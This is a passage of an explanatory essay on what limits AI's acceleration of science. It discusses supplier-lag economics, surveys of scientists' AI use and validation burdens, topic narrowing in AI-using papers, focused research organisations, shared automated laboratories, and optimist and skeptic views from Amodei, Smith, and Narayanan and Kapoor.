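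Prices are another possible explanation. When a supplier lags, its goods become relatively expensive, and its customers may buy different amounts of them without inventing any less. To check this, the team also looked at patents. Both sectors and individual firms patented less when patenting varied more among the patent classes whose ideas they used. This is probably the paper's most relevant result on dependence between fields, because it concerns ideas rather than purchases of parts. However, it relies on citations to establish who uses whose ideas, so it shares the weaknesses of citation data.

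In *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, the economists Fernald and Piga (2023) object first to the paper's productivity data, which come from a detailed dataset on manufacturing. Other sources show productivity growth slowing after the early 1970s, speeding up in the mid-1990s and slowing again in the mid-2000s, but this dataset shows a very different pattern. The difference is a problem for the paper because it tries to explain why 1997 to 2007 was a poor decade for productivity, while other data show faster growth at the start of that decade.

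They then checked whether odd figures for the shares of income going to labour and capital had produced the result, but correcting these strengthened it, if anything. When they repeated the analysis with industry data they consider better, although less detailed, the result reversed, and uneven progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. They call the harm from unbalanced innovation "an intriguing conjecture" that has not been proven.

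The less detailed data are less suited to this test because broad categories combine industries that may be improving at very different rates. If drugs and detergents both count as chemicals, for instance, fast progress in one and slow progress in the other average out, which hides the unevenness whose effect is being measured. That could explain why a true effect would shrink or vanish in the broader data, but it less easily explains why the sign would change. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their results as suggestive and say that further work is needed, and the comment supports that caution. The evidence is not firm enough to settle whether the inputs are complements or to treat the doubling of growth as an established quantity.

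Even if the paper is right, it does not imply a permanent cap on progress. In its account, a breakthrough in the lagging industry lets others use progress that has already happened elsewhere. Once lithium-ion batteries were good enough, for example, they made electric cars practical, as well as drones, which draw on years of progress in other components. The paper measures how much an imbalance holds back progress while it lasts. Its data end in 2007, before modern AI, and cover industries rather than scientific fields.

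### What scientists say is slowing them down

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined a survey of scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed use some form of AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

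Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

Both answers fit a test dependency. If AI helps researchers produce more hypotheses and laboratories run about as many experiments as before, the queue of untested hypotheses grows. But a growing queue is weak evidence of lost progress. Ideas that take almost no effort to produce will pile up even in a laboratory with plenty of capacity, and most scientists had more ideas than they could test long before AI. The backlog slows progress only if it contains better hypotheses than the ones people do test. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told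 Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the survey did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

The bottleneck had not always moved to the laboratory either. According to Gamble, nearly a quarter of respondents said that physical experiments or data collection limited their work, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. If the quarter and the 44% both refer to the whole sample, at least 19 of the 44 percentage points must come from people whose bottleneck moved to some other late stage. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that AI has shifted the constraint than that experiments are now the constraint.

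Checking the AI's work is one of the later stages that takes time. Among scientists who save time with AI, nearly nine in ten spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Respondents in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on validation. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules and a programmer can run the code, but a biologist with a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

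Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can run the whole cycle of proposing and testing ideas on a computer, although computing power, expensive simulations and a lack of good data still limit them. This matches Oettl's comparison of software with drugs and chips. Robotic laboratories could in principle give experimental fields a similar cycle. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that these laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

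The way respondents were recruited is a more serious concern than the size of the sample. With 637 people, a figure like 44% would typically be off by no more than about four points through chance alone. But the researchers recruited respondents through online panels, and Hall notes that frequent AI users may have been overrepresented. Such users are more likely to have seen their bottleneck move, so the true share among all scientists could be well below 44%. The survey also relies on what people remember and believe about two years of their own work, and it did not measure how long any project took.

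Google sells AI to scientists, which is a reason to be careful with the finding of seven hours saved. The finding about bottlenecks could also favour the company, though less obviously, because it attributes the remaining delay to factors outside the AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), published two months earlier, had already called the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

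Codreanu and his co-authors also describe general-purpose language models and specialised models as complements. Their evidence is that scientists use the two for different tasks. Language models help them write, code and analyse, while specialised models make predictions in a particular domain. This division of labour is consistent with an elasticity below 1 but doesn't establish it.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions and considers how AI could speed up discovery. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. In a survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but everyone in the study had signed up for the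 product, and OpenAI employs or pays all three authors. Liao, Shan and Chatterji also point out that gains in some tasks may do little for overall progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

By Amdahl's law, the time AI saves on a project depends on how much of the project the accelerated tasks take up. Blekhman supposes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that reviewing the literature and generating hypotheses takes 5% of a project, so even a hundredfold speed-up of those tasks would save less than 5% of the time. The biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed put all cognitive work at 73%, and speeding that up a hundredfold would make projects about 3.6 times as fast. Records of scientists' messages to AI can't show which share is nearer the truth, because a scientist may send fifty messages about a paragraph and none about a month at the microscope.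 Finding out would require records of how long each stage of real projects lasts, from before and after the researchers began to use AI.

### AI and the topics with the most data

Surveys and usage records describe the past year or two, whereas *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify papers that use AI from their titles and abstracts, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

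Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, which could explain these differences. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared people who had started from similar positions, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

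They also measured the range of topics. A computer program turned each paper into 768 numbers, which act as coordinates on a map where papers about similar subjects lie close together. The team then drew batches of papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and compared how much of the map each batch spanned. The range of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller. It was narrower in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of some 200 subfields.

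The team looked at why AI might favour some topics over others. A topic's original impact and its priority for funders were almost unrelated to how much scientists used AI on it, but the availability of data appeared to matter a great deal. This fits the contrast between AlphaFold and the virtual cell models. If scientists apply AI mainly where data already exist, fields with little data could fall further behind, and other fields may depend on them.

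Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, an essay by a neuroscientist, reports that the range of topics under investigation "shrinks by nearly 5 percent". That figure comes from Hao and colleagues, who compared AI papers with other papers. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, so AI has not narrowed science as a whole by anything like 5%. The figure is also a distance on an abstract map, so it doesn't mean that one topic in twenty has disappeared.

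Hao and colleagues report a further sign of crowding. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. The researchers take this to mean that many people are working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results. However, the papers that cite a given AI paper cover a range of topics about 3.5% wider than those that cite a non-AI paper. The narrowing therefore seems to come from which problems people choose to use AI on, not from AI papers limiting the range of later work.

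Most of the AI in these papers is also older, such as programs that sort measurements into categories. Language models became common only in the last few years of the data, and Hao and colleagues call their results for that period preliminary. Language models may spread more evenly across fields than earlier tools did, because they can help scientists read, write and plan even in fields with little data. A majority of the scientists in the Google survey said that AI had given them more insight into other disciplines and had broadened research agendas, but about half said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work.

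Paper counts are becoming a worse measure of progress. Persuasion describes a study of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review) in which using language models was associated with posting 36% to 60% more manuscripts. If AI makes papers easier to write, a field may publish far more while its experiments go no faster, and paper counts would hide that bottleneck.

Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and computer science, where much of the work on AI itself appears, so their data can't show whether the fields that AI speeds up most are getting further ahead of the rest. The data also can't show whether other fields need the neglected topics. A narrower range of topics would do little harm if the abandoned ones were dead ends, but a great deal if one of them would have provided a measurement needed for research on a disease. Hao and colleagues think that AI will have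 to help scientists collect new kinds of observations, as well as analyse the ones they have.

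## How a lagging field can be relieved or bypassed

Scientists who depend on a lagging field can speed it up or work around it. They can predict a result instead of measuring it, move money and people into the slow field, share facilities and data, use the fast fields to build better instruments, or choose goals that don't need the slow field. Each approach has worked somewhere, though most are hard to apply to clinical trials.

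### Predicting instead of measuring

A model can replace a measurement once laboratories have made enough similar measurements to train it, as AlphaFold did for the shapes of single proteins. Pushmeet Kohli set up the AI for Science programme at Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026), he writes that the problem suited AI because it had a vast number of possible shapes to search, a clear way to score each answer, and many measured structures to train on. Even with these advantages, he writes, the 2018 version beat its rivals but was too inaccurate to be useful to scientists, and the team had to redesign it.

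The need for data is awkward, because a field that measures slowly has usually measured little, as the developers of virtual cells have found.

A model that can't replace an experiment may still help researchers choose which experiments to run. For example, if the University of Florida group had tried only the crystals that passed its computer checks, its success rate would have tripled, though the gain would probably be smaller for new targets.

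Google DeepMind reports a similar case in medicine. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two, and the company's Co-Scientist system picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of the system's did. The test was small, however. If two of the five drugs work, three drugs picked at random would include both 30% of the time.

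Filters are most useful when researchers know how far to trust them. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted structure, so a biologist can see which parts still need measuring. Nobody has produced comparable scores for open-ended hypotheses. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads work on Co-Scientist, warns that one invented claim deep in a long answer can make the whole answer worthless.

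### Moving money and people

In Jones's model, an extra experiment becomes more valuable as computation gets cheaper, so a funder should move money toward experiments.

Moving people into a lagging field is hard. Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, notes that a human scientist takes decades to train, whereas an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps) can switch subjects easily. But a field that lags because it lacks technicians, nurses or patients gains little from more agents. Smith also cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that the expansion of American research lowered the average ability of researchers by 37% to 53%, because the ablest people tend to go into research first. If a field doubles its staff and average ability falls by a fifth, its output rises by 60% rather than 100%.

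Spending on AI may even draw money away from the lagging field. Google DeepMind expects laboratories to spend more on agents in total, even as each unit of AI capability gets cheaper, because agents will take on longer and more complex tasks. It also expects junior scientists to worry that their institutions are buying computing instead of hiring. Using an agent for literature reviews can free money for experiments, but leaving a technician's post empty to pay for the agent makes the lag worse.

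### Organisations that build one missing tool

*Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Adam Marblestone et al., Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) attributes the steep fall in the cost of DNA sequencing to a fortunate mix of a government megaproject, academic discoveries and industrial engineering. It argues that many smaller gaps remain because nobody has the job of finding and filling them. Universities rarely provide the engineering teams to build a tool that others can rely on, and companies earn little from a tool that everyone can use.

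In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up focused research organisations (FROs). An FRO runs like a start-up but aims to produce tools or data for anyone to use. It has 10 to 30 full-time staff, costs $20 million to $50 million and lasts three to seven years, after which a company, foundation, government body or other organisation takes over its tools. Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million from more than 30 individuals and institutions for almost a dozen FROs.

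The Parallel Squared Technology Institute, a focused research organisation (FRO), has described methods that let researchers analyse the proteins in nearly 30 times as many samples at once. Bind Research, an FRO with initial support from the British government, will model how small molecules interact with "disordered" proteins, which have no fixed shape, so a single predicted structure is of little use to drug designers.

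Convergent's founders worried that good scientists would not give up academic freedom or company shares to join, but recruitment was manageable. Planning was harder, because many early proposals copied the fixed numerical targets of the US defence research agency DARPA, and the teams could not forecast the right targets years ahead. They now revise their near-term goals several times a year and agree in advance on points at which they might abandon the project. Raising more money midway is also difficult. Even after a team has a working prototype, the tool speeds up a field only if people adopt it.

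The founders wrote this account themselves when their first projects were just beginning to hand over their tools. It is too early to know how much the surrounding fields have gained.

### The Gap Map

In April 2025 Convergent Research released the *Fundamental Development Gap Map v1.0*, a public database of the gaps it had found in 20 fields, with each gap linked to tools or datasets that might fill it. The staff drew on hundreds of conversations with scientists, engineers and people who build organisations. According to Marblestone and his co-authors, scientists seldom work out in detail how to fill such gaps unless someone is credibly offering to fund the work. When Convergent and ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, issued an open call, nearly 100 teams applied, and five joined a six-month programme to develop their ideas.

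Convergent also excludes projects that a university or company could manage, and its founders estimate that this leaves 100 to 200 missing capabilities suited to an FRO. At $20 million to $50 million each, building them all would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion. Even the upper figure is about half the estimated cost of replacing the structures in the Protein Data Bank.

Several of the gaps match the lags in biology, chemistry and medicine:

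| Field | Capability on the map | The lag it would address |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Tools that record changes inside live cells over time | Perturb-seq kills the cells it measures |
| Materials | An archive of recipes that includes failed experiments | Published recipes mostly record successes |
| Chemistry | An open dataset linking structures, synthetic routes, spectra and biological activity | Existing databases are separate or behind paywalls |
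| Medicine | Early studies that forecast later trial results better | Most drugs fail in phase 2 |

The clearest recurring gap across these fields is a shortage of open experimental data. The entry on materials recipes calls for an equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. Other entries call for measured properties of millions of material samples, maps of which drugs act on which targets, and ways to pool clinical trial data without compromising patients' privacy.

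Convergent Research describes the map as illustrative rather than comprehensive, and does not rank the gaps. The gaps included depend on whom the staff talked to, and range as far as voting systems and interstellar probes. A funder can use the map to find projects, but not to identify the current bottleneck.

Convergent prioritizes gaps near the "trunk" of what it calls the tech tree, where one capability supports many later ones. Kohli's team looks for what he calls "root node" problems, whose solutions would lead to many discoveries in other fields. It picks those that scientists broadly agree traditional methods will not solve within a decade. His main example is AlphaFold, and he reports that more than three million scientists in 190 countries have used its database.

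Solving a root node frees the dependent fields only if nothing else is holding them back. Structural biologists solved the structures of many cancer drugs' targets long before the drugs were approved, and GNoME predicted crystals but did not make them easier to synthesise. Kohli agrees that laboratories must still make and test the best candidates. Also, if AI can solve only problems with plenty of data and a clear score, the root nodes it solves will tend to be in fields that laboratories have already measured well.

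### Laboratories that anyone can book

*Conjecture Machines*, a Google DeepMind paper that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents have made conjectures easy to produce, while refuting them remains slow and costly. It calls on governments to give all scientists access to agents, prepare public datasets for agents to use, expand the capacity to test ideas, and help peer reviewers use agents.

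To expand testing, DeepMind proposes that public research bodies rent out bench space and machine time to people who want to check computational predictions. It also wants governments to build shared automated laboratories, like the facilities that outside scientists use at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. The company has opened a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays for some independent scientists to test hypotheses they developed with Co-Scientist.

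Public spending on such laboratories is still small. DeepMind cites $100 million from the US National Science Foundation for a national network of facilities, enough to fund two to five focused research organizations. Britain already has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory and has issued a call for ideas. The US government's Genesis Mission will connect the Department of Energy's laboratories with universities and AI companies.

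The White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026), a report to the president on science policy, may lead to more automated laboratories. According to Metatrends' *HYPER-EXPONENTIAL BREAKTHROUGHS*, an investor's newsletter, the report describes laboratories where AI would propose, run and interpret experiments around the clock without people. The newsletter's author, who is close to the automation company Lila Sciences, writes that this is already happening. At the A-Lab, though, people still load the powders and fix the jams.

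Sharing expensive instruments helps mainly by keeping them busy. An instrument that one laboratory would use for 10 hours a week does ten times as much work if a shared facility runs it for 100. This gain comes only once, so it raises the level of research but not its long-run growth rate. That rate goes up only if governments keep adding capacity or each test keeps getting cheaper.

A harder problem for DeepMind's plan is deciding who gets laboratory time. Agents can propose far more plausible hypotheses than any facility can test, so time would still be rationed, and a scientist with an unfashionable idea and no agent could end up further back in the queue. DeepMind also has a commercial interest in the plan, because public laboratories would make its agents more valuable. The proposal could still be right, and Marblestone and his co-authors, who do not sell agents, also want public money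 for shared tools.

### Better instruments and robots

Fast fields can improve a slow field's equipment. To map a brain's wiring, researchers photograph thin slices of tissue with an electron microscope and trace each cell from one slice to the next. Kohli describes a 2024 collaboration in which Jeff Lichtman of Harvard and Viren Jain of Google used AI to reconstruct a piece of human brain half the size of a grain of rice. The images filled more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes), and the reconstruction contained over 150 million synapses (connections between nerve cells), too many to trace by hand.

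With tracing automated, imaging becomes a larger share of the cost. The FRO E11 Bio is building an imaging system meant to make brain mapping a hundred times cheaper. Like the direct detectors in cryo-electron microscopy, it could have a large effect if the other parts of the method are nearly ready.

AI can also design equipment directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes many versions of an algorithm, scores them, and produces new versions from the best ones. Google used it to help design its AI chips. This works well when a computer can do the scoring. For a new catalyst or microscope part, someone usually has to make and measure each version, which limits how fast the search can go.

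Robots are the most direct way to speed up laboratory handling, but they suit only some kinds of work. After several days of meetings with people in the biotech industry, Albergotti (2026) predicted in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson* that humanoid robots will handle mice and slice tissue in the coming years, allowing every laboratory to run day and night. A laboratory that now works 40 hours a week would then work about four times as many hours. Robots would not shorten biological processes such as mouse pregnancy, which takes about three weeks.

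### Choosing goals that avoid the slow field

Researchers can also pick problems that depend less on the slow field. Peltz searched among existing drugs, and the RECOVERY trial tested dexamethasone, whose side effects doctors already knew. Starting with an existing drug avoids the work of designing a molecule and much of the early safety testing, but a trial must still show whether the drug works for the new disease. A company can choose psoriasis, where a trial can show results in 16 weeks, over a disease that takes years to progress.

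Mathematics does not need laboratory experiments. In February 2026 mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems, and DeepMind's Aletheia solved six within the week allowed. Software such as Lean, which Convergent identified as important early in its road-mapping, can automatically check proofs written in a formal language. But mathematicians still have to read and understand the results. Thang Luong, who led the Aletheia work, warns of "proof indigestion" if AI produces proofs faster than people can review them. Review would then become the constraint, though slow review delays the use of a proof less than a slow clinical trial delays a medicine.

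Avoiding a slow field puts the goals that depend on it out of reach. A better psoriasis pill, for example, doesn't help people with Alzheimer's disease. If funders judge science by the number of successes, a shift toward easy goals will look like progress. AI is already causing a similar shift by drawing scientists to topics with plenty of data.

### Whether more intelligence is enough

Amodei is the best-known advocate of the view that AI will eventually get around most of these limits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he accepts that other factors will at first restrict what intelligence can achieve, but argues that intelligent systems will find substitutes for them over time. They might learn from cell cultures what now requires animal experiments, design instruments that collect the missing data, or help to reform clinical trials. Physical laws would still limit progress. He expects AI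 to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

He also argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of the progress in biology, and that scientists could have made many of them earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. The long search for a binding site on KRAS gives his argument some support, because for much of that time researchers may have been missing an idea.

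The most serious objection is that some steps must happen in sequence. Thousands of AI systems can study thousands of diseases at once, but a researcher who needs the result of one trial to design the next has to wait. If a phase 3 trial takes three years, as Insilico expects for rentosertib, at most three can run in sequence within a decade. A compressed century would therefore contain many parallel advances but few long sequences in which each advance depends on the one before.

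Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that reduced deaths by 20 percentage points would need about a fiftieth as many patients as one that reduced them by the 2.8 points seen in the RECOVERY trial. Larger effects would make it easier to find enough patients, but they wouldn't help when a disease takes years to show whether a drug has worked. The argument also assumes that AI will find drugs with large effects, which early trial results do not yet show.

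Smith expects a golden age of science in the next few decades. He argues that computer chips can now supply as many researchers as anyone wants, and that AI can read the whole literature and will almost remove the delay between an experimental result and the theory that explains it. One of his examples is an OpenAI project in which thousands of agents examined an atlas of how disrupting genes affects cells in the mouse brain. The team estimated that the same analysis would have taken people months to a year.

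His examples suggest that theory is often a small part of the work. He notes that Watson and Crick took about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data. If theory takes a tenth of a project, doing it instantly makes the project only 1.1 times as fast. The agents also needed an atlas that someone had already measured, and their findings are meant to guide further experiments. Getting more out of each slow measurement still helps. Smith accepts that some essential task may still need people, but he bets that this won't last much longer.

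Narayanan and Kapoor reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They note that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while measures of real progress stayed flat or declined. For example, 90% of the discoveries that won Nobel prizes in 1970 were less than 20 years old, compared with only 50% in 2015. They concede that all such measures have flaws, and that one measure doesn't count AlphaFold as a disruptive advance.

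One explanation they favour is that scientists can read only so many papers, so as the number grows, they fall back on famous work and miss new ideas. AI would then make matters worse by producing more papers. They also worry about errors, since mistakes in machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Accurate predictions could even prolong a wrong theory, as they did when astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding small circles to the planets' paths. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* similarly argues that current AI predicts well within existing frameworks but is not set up to replace them.

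A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Narayanan and Kapoor were discussing the language models of July 2025, while the optimists they criticised meant very different future systems. A second weakness is that their explanation assumes human readers. If AI can read every paper and pick out the neglected ones, attention becomes less scarce, as Smith expects. But the errors would remain, and AI would not help if scientists asked it only about famous work. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice holds either way. They want developers to stop building literature tools and instead build tools that find errors in scientific code, which would speed up checking, a step that now lags.

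### Who pays for the slow work

In an ordinary market, a scarce input becomes more expensive, and suppliers use the extra income to produce more of it. This works only partly in science. Governments pay for most large instruments, and committees that judge proposals generally give academics free time on synchrotrons. When demand rises, the queue gets longer but the facility earns nothing extra. Renting out time, as DeepMind proposes, would bring in money and show which instruments are most in demand, but it would also favour groups that can already pay.

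Companies that train models on the Protein Data Bank owe the archive nothing, however much they earn. Charging for access would slow research, so the alternatives are taxes or voluntary payments, such as DeepMind's grants for laboratory tests. Convergent Research's focused research organisations rely on donors whose interests may not match the fields' needs, and Convergent's founders know of no other organisation dedicated to creating them.

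Clinical trials work more like a market, because companies pay for them and can recover the cost while their patents last. If AI produces more good drug candidates, hospitals will be able to charge more for running trials and hire more research nurses. But no single company has much reason to pay for a standing trial network or a better laboratory model of a disease, because its competitors would benefit just as much. A company would also have gained little from proving that dexamethasone saved lives, because other manufacturers could sell the same cheap drug.

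Career incentives add to the difficulty, because universities reward papers, and someone who spends five years building an instrument or cleaning a dataset may publish only one. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could force a change by making papers so easy to write that counting them becomes pointless. They suggest rewarding work that is hard to automate, such as new theories. Careful measurement would often qualify too.

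Private automated laboratories may widen the data gap. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are all investing in them, and each will learn which experiments fail as well as which succeed. An open archive of recipes would need the failures most, but a company that shares its failed experiments saves its rivals the cost of repeating them.
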